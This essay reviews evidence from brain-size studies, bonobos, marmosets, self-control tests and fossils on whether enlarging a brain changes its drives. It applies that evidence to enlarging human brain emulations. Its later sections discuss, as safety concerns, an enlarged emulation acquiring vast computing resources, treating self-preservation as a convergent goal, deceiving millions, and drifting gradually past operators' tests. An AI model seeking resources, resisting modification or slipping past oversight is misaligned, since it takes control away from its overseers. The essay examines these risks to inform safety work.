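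People with larger brains tend to be slightly more intelligent. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 between total brain volume and intelligence in 18,426 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Brain volume therefore accounts for 7.6% of the variation in test scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about four IQ points above average.

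Estimates of this correlation have varied. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports that an early analysis of 24 brain-imaging studies found 0.33, while a later one of 148 samples found 0.24, partly because researchers had been more willing to publish strong correlations than weak ones. Poor tests can also lower the estimate. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports only 0.177 from an earlier release of the same study's data, using a single short reasoning test. A reanalysis restricted to healthy adults and better tests found 0.39. Men also have larger brains than women on average but hardly differ from them in average intelligence, so size is clearly not the only thing that affects intelligence.

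Personality is the nearest thing to motives that researchers have measured in large imaging samples. Most of these studies use the Big Five traits: neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood), extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Agreeableness is the most relevant here because it covers warmth, trust and willingness to help.

Chen and Canli (2022), in *Nothing to see here*, reviewed all the published research on these traits and brain structure and found no replicable result in their meta-analysis. *The association between local brain structure and disgust propensity* describes one study of more than 1,000 people in which only neuroticism was correlated with brain volume, and another of 1,107 university students that found little evidence of any association. A third paper, *No evidence for morphometric associations of the amygdala and hippocampus*,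 found no link between the traits and the structure of those two regions. Owens, Hyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical morphometry of the five-factor model of personality*, did find associations in particular patches of cortex in 1,104 people, including one between agreeableness and part of the prefrontal cortex. But these associations are with local shape and thickness, and don't imply that a larger brain makes anyone kinder.

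With 1,107 people, a single test would detect a true correlation of 0.09 about 85% of the time. So if overall brain size is related to agreeableness at all, the relationship is probably less than a third as strong as the one with intelligence. (Researchers who test many brain regions at once need stronger evidence for each, so they could miss somewhat larger effects.)

A correlation too weak to detect among ordinary people could still matter after a large enlargement. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10% of the average, and doubling a brain takes about seven increases of 10%. If each increase shifted a trait by 0.09 standard deviations, doubling would shift it by about 0.65, enough to move an average person to around the 74th percentile. Enlarging the brain 3.5 times would take about 13 increases and move the person to the 88th percentile. Both results are well within the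 ordinary human range. This calculation assumes that the trend continues far beyond any brain that has been scanned and that size causes the whole correlation, so it's only a rough guide to what the null results allow.

The exception for neuroticism is interesting because anxiety also changed in the large-brained guppies and mice. If the association is real and runs in the same direction, larger brains may make people a little calmer. But personality questionnaires can't show why, because someone who solves her problems better will also report fewer worries. They also measure differences between people who all have human drives, so they wouldn't reveal a drive to help that everyone in the sample had to the same degree.

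### People with very large brains

A few people have brains well outside the ordinary range. Macrocephaly is a head circumference more than two standard deviations above average. A large head can contain extra fluid rather than extra brain, so only some people with macrocephaly are relevant here. Many of these people come from families in which large heads are common and harmless. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain reportedly weighed 2,012 grams, about a third more than an average man's and nearly twice the 1,017 grams recorded for another novelist, Anatole France. Their books give little reason to think that the two men wanted different things from life.

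Doctors mostly see large brains in people who have a disorder. Mutations in *PTEN*, a gene that limits cell growth, can cause both a large brain and autism, and children with Sotos syndrome, an overgrowth disorder, often have a large head and learning difficulties. People whose large heads cause no problems rarely see a specialist, so a study based on hospital records would miss most of them and find that large brains go with unusual social behaviour.

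In 2011 Eric Courchesne and colleagues counted neurons in the prefrontal cortex of seven autistic and six non-autistic boys who had died between the ages of two and 16. The autistic boys had 67% more neurons on average, 1.94 billion against 1.16 billion, although their brains were only about 18% heavier than expected for their age. Taken at face value, the counts show that many extra neurons in the region that supports planning can accompany different social behaviour.

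Autism is a poor test of enlargement, however. The extra neurons weren't spread evenly, with 79% more in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex and 29% more nearer the middle. The sample was tiny, and most autistic people don't have unusually large brains. Researchers also disagree about whether autistic people want company less or just find it harder to get along with people who aren't autistic. The second would be a difference in capacity rather than motive.

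The genes involved can also act directly on mature neurons. When Luis Parada's group deleted *Pten* from some neurons in mice after those neurons had formed, the brains grew larger and the mice interacted less with other mice. The brains grew because the neurons became bigger, with more branches and connections, not because there were more of them. The larger brains and the change in social behaviour could therefore both result from the same fault in wiring.

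People with large, healthy brains from families with harmless macrocephaly would be the most informative to study. Researchers could compare them with siblings who have average-sized heads, which would hold upbringing and many genes roughly constant, and test generosity and conformity as well as intelligence. Until someone does this, the evidence from macrocephaly shows that certain ways of enlarging a brain can damage social behaviour, which would matter to an engineer, but it doesn't show that size itself does.

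### Bonobos and chimpanzees

Bonobos and chimpanzees differ by only about 8% in average brain volume, according to *Human Social Evolution*. Their social behaviour is reputed to differ much more. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities, while bonobos from different communities can spend days together. Female bonobos also commonly outrank males.

Recent research casts doubt on the usual summary that bonobos are peaceful and chimpanzees aggressive. For *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) followed individual male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, and recorded every attack or threatening charge that involved them.

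| | Bonobos, Kokolopori | Chimpanzees, Gombe |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts per hour (median) | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Acts with physical contact per hour (median) | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Share of acts between males | 81% | 66% |
| Share in which a male attacked a female | 3% | 32% |
| Share in which a female attacked a male | 16% | 2% |
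| Males' attacks that involved a male coalition | 1% | 13% |

The male bonobos were involved in aggression 2.8 times as often as the male chimpanzees, and in physical fights three times as often. But other field research found more physical aggression among male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda than among male bonobos at Wamba. Both comparisons involved only a few communities, so either result could reflect which groups the researchers happened to follow.

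Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, compared many more groups, nine of chimpanzees and 13 of bonobos, at European zoos. They recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 189 apes and found no overall difference between the species in how often the apes were aggressive. However, female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did, and male chimpanzees directed relatively more of their aggression at females. Aggression also varied a great deal between groups of the same species, and bonobo groups were among both the most and the least aggressive.

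What remains is a difference in lethal violence and in how neighbouring groups get along, which zoo groups can't display because they have no neighbours. Brian Hare, who helped to develop the idea that bonobos evolved to be less aggressive, accepted that it needed refinement but told The New York Times (2024): "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." Even that isn't absolute. Bryon mentioned one killing within a bonobo group, reported in 2025, in CNA's *Are bonobos truly the peaceful counterparts to chimps?*

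These differences may not require different drives. A male bonobo who attacks a female may face several of her allies, while a male chimpanzee usually won't, so the same desire for status and mates could lead them to choose different targets. Mouginot and colleagues suggest something similar for fights between males. Chimpanzees need each other to defend their territory and can call on allies who may inflict severe injuries. A fight can therefore do them more harm than it does bonobos, which may be why they start fewer.

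Some evidence suggests that bonobo and chimpanzee brains differ in chemistry. In *Differential serotonergic innervation of the amygdala in bonobos and chimpanzees*, Stimpson, Barger and colleagues (2015) found that serotonin fibres are more than twice as dense in the bonobo amygdala as in the chimpanzee amygdala. *Comparison of Bonobo and Chimpanzee Brain Microstructure Reveals Differences in Socio-emotional Circuits* adds that two of the bonobo amygdala's nuclei contain more of the tissue in which neurons connect. Serotonin mainly inhibits the amygdala's output neurons, so more of it might dampen emotional reactions.

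Human data make it unlikely that the serotonin difference depends on brain size. Lew, Hanson and colleagues (2019), in *Serotonergic innervation of the human amygdala and evolutionary implications*, measured the same fibres in six people and compared them with Stimpson and colleagues' seven chimpanzees and six bonobos. Humans had significantly denser fibres than chimpanzees in three of the four nuclei, but didn't differ significantly from bonobos in any of them. On this measure a bonobo resembles a human more than it does a chimpanzee, although its brain is less than a third the size of ours. (*Human Social Evolution* describes the human density in two nuclei as significantly higher than in bonobos too, which Lew and colleagues' tests don't support.)

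The link from serotonin to sociable behaviour is less secure. Lew and colleagues had predicted that humans, as an unusually social species, would have more fibres than either ape. But *Serotonergic innervation of the amygdala is increased in autism spectrum disorder* reports that people with Williams syndrome, who are often exceptionally friendly to strangers, tend to have fewer of these fibres than other people, while autistic people tend to have slightly more. Neither trend was statistically significant, but both run opposite to what the ape comparison would suggest. The aggression of male bonobos at Kokolopori is also hard to explain if their amygdalas are typical of the species and serotonin restrains aggression.

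Breeding for tameness is a simpler example of selection changing an animal's social motives without enlarging its brain. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the animals that were least hostile to people. Within decades his foxes sought out human company and wagged their tails at visitors. *Human Social Evolution* describes the difference in brain volume between tame and unselected foxes as negligible. The same review gives an average brain volume of 100 cm³ for dogs and 140 cm³ for wolves, so dogs became much more interested in people while their brains got smaller.

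### Marmosets

Common marmosets are small South American monkeys with a brain of about eight grams, a fiftieth of the weight of a chimpanzee's. They live in family groups in which fathers, older siblings and other helpers carry and feed the infants. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive marmosets may hand over up to 80% of the food they get in food-sharing tests. An adult often takes the initiative, holding out the food and calling until a young marmoset comes to fetch it, while chimpanzees rarely do anything comparable.

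Judith Burkart and colleagues tested 15 primate species, including humans, in a 2014 experiment called the group service test. An animal could pull a handle to bring food within reach of others in its group, but it couldn't get the food itself because it had to keep hold of the handle. The researchers compared how often animals pulled the handle when there was food to deliver and when there was none. The best predictor of a species' generosity was how much individuals other than the mother help care for infants, according to *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*.

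Humans fit this pattern. In most cultures, people other than the mother provide about half of a child's care after early infancy, whereas mothers in other ape species provide nearly all of it (*The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*). The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued that any species that raises its young this way needs helpers who have some motive to help. If she is right, humans and marmosets could have evolved similar drives separately because both raise their young with helpers, even though human brains are more than 150 times the size of marmoset brains.

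Apart from humans, all the species in Burkart's sample that raise their young with helpers belonged to one family of monkeys, so the link between helpers and generosity rests on perhaps two independent origins. The link also fits azure-winged magpies, which have helpers and are generous, and their much larger relatives, ravens, which have no helpers and have failed tests of generosity. But *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists cotton-top tamarins and meerkats among the species that have shown no generosity, though both raise their young with helpers.

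Generosity also varies within a species. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart, 2015) analysed data from 49 marmosets and found that groups with more female helpers were less generous and less tolerant. Females compete for the chance to breed, so they may have less reason to help raise another female's young. A marmoset may want only to feed its own group's infants, which is a much narrower motive than a child's apparent wish to see an adult stranger get help.

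Still, the marmoset is the best counterexample to the idea that generous motives need a large brain. A drive to give food away can exist in an eight-gram brain, and chimpanzees, whose brains are 50 times as large, mostly lack it. Brain size might have mattered indirectly in humans. Large-brained babies need years of feeding, which would make helpers more valuable and could have favoured people who liked to help. Growing brains would then have changed human motives through natural selection over many generations, without extra neurons directly changing what an individual wants.

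### Self-control across species

The best evidence on the other side comes from self-control, which does seem to improve with brain size. In 2014 Evan MacLean and many colleagues gave two tests to 567 animals of 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The researchers then switched to a transparent tube. An animal that could restrain itself still went round to the open end, while one that couldn't bumped into the plastic in front of the food. In the other task, the animal repeatedly found food under the same container and then watched somebody move the food to a different one. It failed if it searched the original container.

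*The comparative science of “self-control”* reports that absolute brain volume best predicted how well a species did on self-control tests, while social group size was not a strong predictor. If larger brains make animals less impulsive, an enlarged brain might behave as though its drives had weakened.

The relationship with brain size is less general than those results suggest. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis, reports that the correlation was significant only among anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes), with a P value below 0.01, compared with 0.71 for the other mammals. Anthropoids were also the only group that did better than chance on the moved-food task. But some groups contained very few species (only three for birds), so their failure to beat chance doesn't prove much.

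Birds did far better with the cylinder. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that all three species performed about as well as great apes. Brain size did predict performance among the birds, as Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains*, but a bird could match a primate with a much larger brain. Birds pack their neurons very tightly, so brain volume understates how many they have, though even a raven has far fewer neurons than a chimpanzee. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results in an even smaller bird. Parrots did badly, although they can wait a long time for a better reward, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* questions whether the cylinder measures motor self-regulation well.

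Both tests seem to measure capacity rather than motive. Every animal that reaches for the food wants it. Those that go round to the open end are no less interested in it, and they get it sooner than those that keep hitting the plastic. Michael Beran objects in *The comparative science of “self-control”* that this isn't self-control in the usual sense, because the animal never has to give up a smaller reward for a larger one. It only has to stop a movement that doesn't work.

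Motives can still affect the score, as they probably did when human adults wouldn't wait for extra snacks. A very hungry animal may lunge at visible food that it would approach calmly after a meal, and species may differ in how exciting they find the food.

Greater restraint could still change what an animal does. Suppose a woman is angry with a colleague but wants to keep her job. If she could better control her first reaction, she would shout less often while being just as angry, and an observer might call her gentler. So MacLean's results are evidence that a larger brain can change which drives an animal acts on, at least in monkeys and apes, but they don't show that it adds or removes any drives.

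### Canine teeth and the fossil record

Fossils could in principle show whether human motives changed before or after human brains grew. Canine teeth are the best clue. In the other great apes, males threaten and bite rivals with their canines, which are longer than the females'. In humans, the male canine has shrunk to about the size of the female's.

This change began early. *From Lucy to Kadanuumuu* reports a general consensus that male and female canines already differed less in *Sahelanthropus* and *Ardipithecus*, the earliest known members of the human lineage, than in other great apes. According to *Elliptical Fourier analysis of hominoid radius shape*, *Ardipithecus ramidus* lived about 4.4 million years ago and had small canines similar to our own. Its brain was probably 300 to 350 cm³, slightly smaller than a chimpanzee's. The canines had therefore shrunk at least 1.4 million years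 before most brain growth, which took place in the past two to three million years.

Owen Lovejoy and others have inferred that males had begun to compete less through fighting, perhaps because females preferred mates who brought food. That would be a major change in social motives in an animal with an ape-sized brain. It would also fit Raghanti and colleagues' proposal that the striatum's chemistry changed at the origin of the human lineage, though fossils can't confirm this because they don't preserve dopamine fibres.

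Inferring motives from teeth is very uncertain, however. *Comparative Context of Hard‐Tissue Sexual Dimorphism in Early Hominins* concludes that the reasons for the smaller canines are unclear and mentions changes in chewing as an alternative explanation. The same review describes a later relative of ours, *Paranthropus boisei*, whose males probably had much larger skulls than the females but had very similar canines. A large difference in size between the sexes often means that males fight over mates, so males with small canines could still have fought, using their hands, sticks or stones.

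Canine size can mislead us about how often apes fight, though perhaps not about how dangerous their fights are. Male bonobos have smaller canines than male chimpanzees, yet those at Kokolopori fought more often than the chimpanzees at Gombe. Even if early human ancestors did become less violent, most of the cooperative motives that distinguish children from chimpanzees leave no trace in teeth. The fossils are therefore consistent with either an early change in motives or a much later one.

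The table sets out what each case suggests about whether brain size itself changes drives.

| Case | Difference in brain size | What happens to motives or behaviour | Main confounders | Does size seem to change drives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic microcephaly | Neocortex about half the normal volume; whole brain near ape size in severe cases | Late speech and disability, but no reported loss of human social motives | Epilepsy, uneven shrinkage, human upbringing; no formal tests of motives | Probably not |
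| Ordinary human variation | About 10% per standard deviation | Correlation of about 0.28 with intelligence; none that replicates with personality, except possibly neuroticism | Narrow range of sizes; questionnaires | Not noticeably within this range |
| Macrocephaly | More than two standard deviations above average in head size | Normal in many families; unusual social behaviour in some disorders | Genes that also alter wiring; doctors mostly see people with problems | Unclear |
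| Bonobos and chimpanzees | About 8% | Different targets of aggression, and less lethal violence in bonobos | Ecology, female alliances, variation between groups | No; behaviour differs without a large change in size |
| Marmosets | About a fiftieth of a chimpanzee's | More generous with food than chimpanzees | Few independent origins of shared infant care; perhaps a narrower drive | No; generosity doesn't need a large brain |
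| Self-control in 36 species | From small birds and rodents to elephants | Better restraint in larger-brained monkeys and apes | Hunger, doubtful tests, exceptions among birds | It changes control over drives, but not clearly the drives |
| *Ardipithecus* | Close to a chimpanzee's | Smaller canines, and perhaps less fighting between males | Diet, weapons, teeth as a poor guide to motives | Perhaps not, but the evidence is very weak |

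## What the ape evidence implies for enlarging an emulation

Suppose an engineer wants to enlarge a faithful emulation of one person by a factor of 3.71, the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size in the scans by Blostein and colleagues. She has to decide which parts will grow, and her choice affects how much she can learn about the result from the comparison between apes and humans.

### Three ways to enlarge an emulation

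She could enlarge every part equally, or enlarge each part by as much as it grew from ape to human, which was only 1.97-fold for the striatum. She could also enlarge only the cortex, since it does much of the reasoning. The cortex makes up about 82% of the brain's mass, so it would have to grow 4.3-fold to make the whole brain 3.71 times as large.

The table starts from a brain of 1,350 cm³ with a striatum of about 22 cm³, based on the two people Barger and colleagues measured.

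| Enlargement | Whole brain | Striatum | Striatum's share of the brain | Share relative to an ordinary human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 cm³ | 22 cm³ | 1.6% | 100% |
| Every part equally | 5,010 cm³ | 81 cm³ | 1.6% | 100% |
| Along the path from ape to human | 5,010 cm³ | 43 cm³ | 0.9% | 53% |
| Cortex alone | 5,010 cm³ | 22 cm³ | 0.4% | 27% |

The hypothalamus is missing from the table because neither team measured it.

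As far as anyone has measured, evolution never enlarged a brain uniformly. Brain regions grew by different amounts between apes and humans, and proportions also differ between humans and monkeys. *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation* reports that the prefrontal cortex makes up 22% of the grey matter in humans and 15% in rhesus macaques. The ape comparison is therefore evidence about enlarging regions by different amounts, and bears on uniform enlargement only by analogy.

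Even the second plan is less definite than it looks in the table, because it is based on only two species. The striatum's share would instead fall to about 71% of the ordinary human value if it followed Barger and colleagues' trend for apes, but only to 89% if it followed their trend for monkeys and apes together. The trends among living children would reduce the putamen's share to about 57% and the caudate's to 65%.

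An emulation also has simulated neurons and connections but no volume. The human nucleus accumbens has about a third fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than the chimpanzee's. If density fell by this much across the whole striatum, the human striatum would have only about 1.3 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, while the primate scaling rule implies about 3.5 times as many for the whole brain. The striatum's share of the brain's neurons would then be roughly 38% of the chimpanzee value, compared with 53% for its share of volume. An engineer who copied the changes from ape to human would get different emulations depending on whether she matched volumes or neuron counts.

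Engineers might well prefer to enlarge only the cortex, because they would mostly want better reasoning. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, lists training a new emulation with ten times as many cortical neurons among "extraordinarily dangerous experiments". If the cortex's volume also grew tenfold, the striatum's share of brain volume would drop to about 12% of normal. The nearest natural case is people with *ASPM* mutations, whose neocortex is half the normal size, but that is a much smaller change and in the opposite direction.

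### How much the motivational gap should change anyone's mind

The fact that brains grew and motives changed is a weak argument that growth probably changes motives. The motivational gap between apes and humans supports this conclusion only to the extent that the gap is more likely if enlargement by itself changes drives than if it preserves them.

Let $q$ be the probability that everything else that changed in the human lineage would have produced a gap anyway. Let $e$ be the probability that enlargement would have produced one, if it does change drives. Treating these as independent,

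$$P(\text{gap} \mid \text{preserves}) = q, \qquad P(\text{gap} \mid \text{changes}) = 1 - (1-q)(1-e).$$

For illustration, take $q = 0.9$ and $e = 0.8$. The gap then has a probability of 90% if enlargement preserves drives and 98% if it changes them. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should end up at

$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.90} \approx 52\%$$

for the hypothesis that enlargement changes drives. The most famous fact about humans and apes has moved her by two percentage points.

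The result depends heavily on $q$. If other changes had only a 20% chance of producing a gap, the same calculation would give 81%. But a high value of $q$ is easy to defend, because Belyaev's foxes became friendly within decades without larger brains, and selection had millions of years to act on social behaviour in the human lineage. Hirter and colleagues suggest that selection may have acted partly through dopamine.

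The evidence in the other direction is also weak, for a similar reason. Humans kept the drives they share with other apes, including hunger, fear and an interest in company, even though their brains more than tripled in size. But natural selection would have removed anyone whose larger brain left them uninterested in food. Growth could have damaged drives repeatedly, with selection repairing them each time. An emulation would have no such correction unless its operators provided it.

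The next table applies the same reasoning to the cases that separate brain size from other changes. Its probabilities are illustrative guesses, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Observation | Probability if enlargement preserves drives | Probability if it changes them | Which hypothesis gains, and by what factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and apes have different motives | 90% | 98% | Changes, 1.1 |
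| Humans kept the drives they share with apes | 95% | 80% | Preserves, 1.2 |
| Guppies and mice with larger brains seem calmer | 30% | 50% | Changes, 1.7 |
| Personality hardly varies with brain size in healthy people | 90% | 60% | Preserves, 1.5 |
| Microcephaly brings no reported loss of social motives | 80% | 50% | Preserves, 1.6 |

Starting from 50% and multiplying these factors, as though the observations were independent, gives a probability of about 39% that enlargement changes drives. That figure isn't very reliable, because slightly different guesses would put it above 50%. Each of the last three observations in the table shifts the estimate more than the gap does, although researchers collected most of that evidence for other purposes and rarely tested motives directly.

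The table omits marmosets and bonobos because they don't test enlargement. But they show that motives can differ without a matching difference in brain size, which is a reason to choose a high $q$.

Raising marmosets with the human *ARHGAP11B* gene to adulthood and measuring how much food they share could change the estimate much more, because the two hypotheses predict different results here, whereas both predict the motivational gap. The chance that these marmosets would share as much as their ordinary siblings might be 85% if enlargement preserves drives, but only 25% if it changes them. Normal sharing would then lower a 50% belief that enlargement changes drives to 23%, while abnormal sharing would raise it to 83%. These numbers are also guesses, and researchers would still have to show that the gene doesn't harm the rest of the brain.

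### Enlarging an adult instead of an embryo

Evolution enlarged brains by making embryos produce more neurons. Each child's neurons competed for targets, and the child then learned for years with its drives already at work. An adult emulation's neuron count would instead quadruple overnight, when it already had memories, skills and friends.

The LessWrong thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* notes that there is no precedent for adding sections of brain matter to an existing brain. A surgeon would have to thread new fibres among the existing ones. This would be much easier in software, but an engineer would still have to decide where the new connections go and how strong they are.

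One method would leave the emulation's motives unchanged, at least at first. Suppose neuron A sends neuron B a signal of strength 8. The engineer replaces A with four identical copies that each send B a signal of 2, so B still receives 8. If she does this throughout the brain and connects every copy of A to every copy of B, the number of connections rises sixteenfold and the emulation behaves just as before.

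The emulation also gains nothing, since four neurons that always do the same thing are no more useful than one. It becomes more capable only when the copies start to differ, through random variation or learning, and its motives could then drift too. The main danger in this method therefore comes from what the extra neurons learn, rather than from adding them.

What trains the new neurons therefore matters a great deal. If they learn while the emulation lives an ordinary life, its existing drives will reward or discourage what they do, much as a child's drives shape a growing cortex. But to save time, an operator might train them on programming problems and reward every correct answer. That would add a source of motives with no counterpart in human evolution, so we could not use the ape evidence to predict the result.

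Chemical signals need a correction too. Four times as many dopamine neurons would release four times as much dopamine unless each released less, and the right amount isn't always obvious from a wiring diagram. Byrnes describes cells in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts during suckling. Researchers took decades to explain these bursts. They depend partly on chemicals that the cells release from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. An engineer who quadrupled these cells without understanding them could change the size or timing of the bursts.

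Evolution also changed the body along with the brain, while an emulation has only the body its operators simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether an emulation needs a close copy of the original body or just a body that provides sensible feedback. The body's details may matter more for drives than for reasoning. Hunger depends on signals from the stomach, fat and blood, so a simulated body that never runs short of energy could leave the hunger circuits intact but unused.

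Starting from an emulated infant would be closer to how evolution enlarged brains. The researcher Carl Shulman gives a reason to consider this in a comment on the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade*, where he notes that large improvements to an adult brain are difficult because much of the variation in human ability arises in early brain development. He was writing about brain-computer interfaces, and was more hopeful about emulations. But an infant has no adult values to preserve. Its operators would have to raise it, and would lose the main attraction of augmentation, which is starting with someone whose character people already know.

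### How unchanged drives can produce new goals

Even if every drive survived enlargement, the emulation's goals would change, and some of the new ones could be dangerous. For example, two people, Ana and Ben, might each want other people's approval and want others to do well. Ana gives the two drives equal weight, while Ben gives approval twice as much weight as others' welfare. Each chooses the available option with the highest weighted total. The numbers below are invented.

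| Option | Approval | Benefit to others | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a neighbour | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tell a flattering lie | 3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Organise a city's food supply | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Win millions of admirers with lies | 20 | −8 | 12 | 32 |

Anyone can do the first two things, and when those are the only options, Ana and Ben both help the neighbour. If both are enlarged until all four options are open to them, Ana organises the food supply and Ben deceives millions of people. Neither has acquired a new drive, and the weights have not changed.

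This is a problem for the plan to emulate particularly moral people, because an ordinary life may never offer the choices that would distinguish Ana from Ben. Danaher worries in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* that repeated augmentation could exaggerate a person's existing flaws, and contrasts augmenting Florence Nightingale with augmenting Hitler. Ben would be harder to screen out than Hitler, because nobody would have thought to reject him.

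Danaher also suggests that a benevolent person could reason her way to a terrible goal. A superintelligent human might, out of ordinary compassion, become an antinatalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence, and conclude that human extinction would be best. The example is a little unfair to antinatalists, whose view doesn't by itself imply killing anyone. Most people who hear their arguments aren't persuaded, but part of the reason may be attachment to particular friends and places. A mind that could follow much longer chains of argument might give such attachments less weight, even if it felt them just as strongly.

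Greater ability also makes some goals attractive whatever the underlying drives. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources as goals that help with almost any other goal. An enlarged emulation that wants to cure a disease might have a great deal of use for a billion computers, while a person with the same wish would have little. If the emulation tried to acquire them, its operators could mistake this for a new desire for power.

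The same review summarises Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If that is right, greater intelligence would not in itself force an enlarged emulation to abandon human goals. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not about what happens to the goals of an existing mind when it is enlarged. In a human brain, the parts involved in reasoning and the parts involved in motivation are densely connected, so an engineer can't assume she can change one without affecting the other.

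An emulation enlarged uniformly could therefore keep its human goals and still be something nobody should trust. Most tyrants had human goals, as Ben does when he wishes to be admired.

### Hopes and doubts about augmentation

Bostrom expected emulations to begin with something like human motives. But he worried that a motivation system as complicated and poorly understood as ours might become corrupted as intelligence rose far beyond the human range, and that an imperfect copy might preserve someone's intellect but not her whole personality. The ape evidence suggests that basic drives can survive growth of the size seen in human evolution, provided that something keeps correcting them, but it doesn't remove either worry.

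Sceptics of augmentation often point to how easily chemistry alters people. Antidepressants change emotional responses, and a small variation in an enzyme that breaks down dopamine measurably affects thinking. They argue that if such small changes alter someone's personality, making her far more intelligent should alter it much more.

This is a good argument against careless enlargement, but changing a brain's size is different from changing its chemistry. A drug changes the signals that set how strongly a person wants things, whereas an enlargement that kept those signals in balance would not. Healthy people's brains vary considerably in size with little detectable effect on personality, so a larger intervention doesn't necessarily change motives more. The objection is much stronger if engineers can't keep the chemistry in balance. The NPY measurements suggest that this balance shifts with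 brain size in other primates, and nobody knows the right balance for a brain of 5,000 cm³.

Some commenters on *Superintelligence 14* point to brain injury, which can drastically change a person's character. Injuries destroy tissue in particular places, so they resemble a botched enlargement more than an even one. One commenter adds that an engineered AI tested for years might be safer to augment, because its makers could trace where its values came from. *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites a counterargument from Jilk and colleagues, who think it will be hard to prove anything about the behaviour of any very capable AI, whether or not it resembles a brain.

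Byrnes distinguishes the brain's learning algorithms and innate drives from what a person has learned, including beliefs and desires. In the kind of emulation he thinks feasible, programmers would understand the algorithms well enough to write them as readable code, and would then load one person's learned content from a scan. An engineer could enlarge the cortex of such an emulation without changing the code for the drives. This supports the claim that the drives would survive, but many of the desires that make someone a decent person would be in the learned part, which is the part that grows.

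Byrnes argues that the same understanding would let other people rewrite the drives, for example to make an emulation whose only drive is to maximise a company's share price. He would prefer an emulation that nobody could interpret and that broke whenever someone altered it, because operators could then run many fast copies of a kind, intelligent person but do nothing else with them. He doesn't think this is achievable. If he is right, anyone who can enlarge an emulation safely can probably also make a dangerous one, and the ape evidence has no bearing on which they will choose.

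In the comment on *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman is more hopeful. He thinks emulations could be "gradually enhanced" into superintelligent minds derived from humans, or at least copied and run faster on more hardware. Copying and speeding up avoid the question of whether a larger brain keeps the same motives, because they leave the brain's size, proportions and wiring unchanged. They may still change behaviour, since a person who thinks a hundred times faster than her friends will probably find their company frustrating.

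Enlarging the emulation gradually would let the operators catch changes along the way, but only if they compare each version with the original. Enlarging it 3.71-fold in steps of 10% takes about 14 steps. Suppose each step makes the emulation less generous by 0.05 standard deviations, and the operators' tests can detect only changes larger than 0.2. If they compare each version only with the one before, they will miss the entire change of 0.7, whereas comparing with the original would reveal it at the fifth step, when it reaches 0.25.

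The emulation might help protect its own values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes an argument that an agent should avoid changing its own goals, because its future self would then do less of what it now wants. The argument applies only if the agent judges future outcomes by its present goals, can predict how a modification will affect its later behaviour, and has goals that don't favour being modified. A human emulation would meet these conditions only partly. A kind person would normally refuse a change that she knew would make her cruel, but nobody can yet predict what extra neurons would do to her. People also often want to change what they want, such as smokers who wish they didn't crave cigarettes.

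### When an enlarged emulation becomes neuromorphic AI

At some point an altered emulation is no longer a copy of anyone. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that enough changes and improvements will turn emulations into neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's design without reproducing a particular person or a normal human mind. The thread gives no exact threshold, but a practical one is the point at which evidence about people stops being a good guide to what the system will want.

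By this standard, an emulation enlarged by copying each neuron is still an emulation on the first day, because it behaves exactly like the original. It may remain one for years if its new neurons learn from an ordinary life, just as a woman is the same person at 40 as she was at 20. The other two enlargement plans leave the human range sooner. Among ordinary children, the putamen's share is only about 18% smaller in the largest brains than in the smallest. Following the path from ape to human would cut the striatum's share by 47%, and enlarging the cortex alone would cut it by 73%. No known person has a brain like either of these, so it would be safer to treat both as neuromorphic AI until tests showed otherwise.

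Engineers could also change an emulation's motives without enlarging it. According to the thread, they could change how many receptors each simulated cell has, in patterns that never occur naturally, and so change what the emulation finds pleasurable. An emulation altered this way could keep the human brain's 86 billion neurons and want nothing that a human wants. Replacing large parts of the simulated brain with other software could have the same effect.

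The label matters because the case for trusting an emulation is that it inherits a person's values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that a neuromorphic AI may lack the safeguards of an exact copy, and that even an exact copy may behave less morally than the original person because its surroundings and abilities are so different. Jilk and colleagues still prefer brain-like designs to other AI because knowledge of human drives would help developers anticipate dangers and plan the system's training. This knowledge becomes less useful as the system's drives become less human.

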